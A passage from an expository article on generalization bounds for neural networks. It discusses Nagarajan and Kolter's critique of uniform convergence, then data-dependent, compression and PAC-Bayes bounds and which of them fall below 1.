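Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem concerns particular examples, and they note that uniform convergence might still work for networks trained with explicit regularization such as weight decay. Some readers drew a broader conclusion from the paper, which won an Outstanding New Directions award at the 2019 machine-learning conference NeurIPS. A later forum post about it was titled *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*.

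Nagarajan and Kolter's result also applies only to two-sided bounds. In the linear example, the classifier does worse on $S'$ than on new data, which is harmless. A guarantee for users only has to rule out a test error far above the training error. In principle a one-sided bound could do this, but the standard techniques control both directions. Nagarajan and Kolter show that even PAC-Bayes bounds, usually stated in one direction, are nearly vacuous in their examples.

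One can also apply uniform convergence to a simpler surrogate predictor. Setting $w_2=0$ in the linear example leaves a classifier with very few weights, for which ordinary bounds are small. One can then calculate how often $w_2$ changes the prediction on a new example. With $D=1{,}000m$ this probability is again about 0.004%, and adding it to the surrogate's bound gives a good guarantee for the original classifier. Nagarajan and Kolter point out that uniform convergence cannot be used for the second step here. The calculation is possible because the distribution of the noise is known. For photographs, nobody knows which part of the weights to remove or how often that part changes the prediction.

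More recent work lets the class depend on the training set $S$, so that the bound covers only the weights the algorithm visits while training on $S$. The harmful pair then never arises, because the classifier trained on $S$ need not belong to the set for $S'$. However, a class chosen using the data no longer satisfies the assumptions of the standard theorems. The proofs therefore add a term for how much information the set of visited weights contains about the training examples, or they assume stability, meaning that replacing one example changes the outcome of training only slightly.

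The bound must also account for the size of the set visited during training. A training path can occupy only a small part of a space with millions of dimensions, so these bounds use the path's fractal dimension or topological quantities instead of the number of weights. This approach addresses the objection to a fixed class, but the information term is hard to evaluate for a real network, and a stability assumption needs its own justification.

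### Which bounds are below 1

The easiest way to get a useful guarantee is to keep some data out of training. With 10,000 held-out images, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 99% confidence that the true error is at most 1.5 percentage points above the measured error. However, Dziugaite and colleagues observe that such a bound does not explain why the network generalizes.

Some bounds computed from the training data are also below 1. Kolter's research group, Locus Lab (2019), noted in a blog post on the uniform-convergence paper that such bounds were for modified networks, while bounds for the original networks were large. For example, Dziugaite and Roy's bound on MNIST covers only the noisy network. In 2019 Wenda Zhou, Victor Veitch and colleagues obtained a bound below 1 on ImageNet for a network that they had compressed and then also optimized with random weights. Lei and Xie's 2026 bound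 covers the original network, but only with one hidden layer and on easy two-class tasks.

None of these methods multiplies norms over many layers. Compression bounds measure a network's complexity by the length of its compressed description instead of by norms. The bound for finite classes gives a network that fits into 3.6 million bits (about 450 kilobytes) a complexity term below 1 on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, whatever its Lipschitz constant.

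The PAC-Bayes method measures how much noise the network tolerates on the training data. In the numerical example, the noise level that is safe for every possible input is only $8\times10^{-5}$. With a prior centred at zero, the noise would have to be about 0.057, almost three times a typical weight, for the noisy network's own bound to fall below 1. Few networks would still work with that much noise, which is one reason to centre the prior at the initial weights, as Dziugaite and Roy did.

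These results support two ideas from the norm-based literature, distance from initialization and tolerance to noise, but not the product of spectral norms. That product enters the PAC-Bayes proof only in the step that extends the guarantee to the network without noise.
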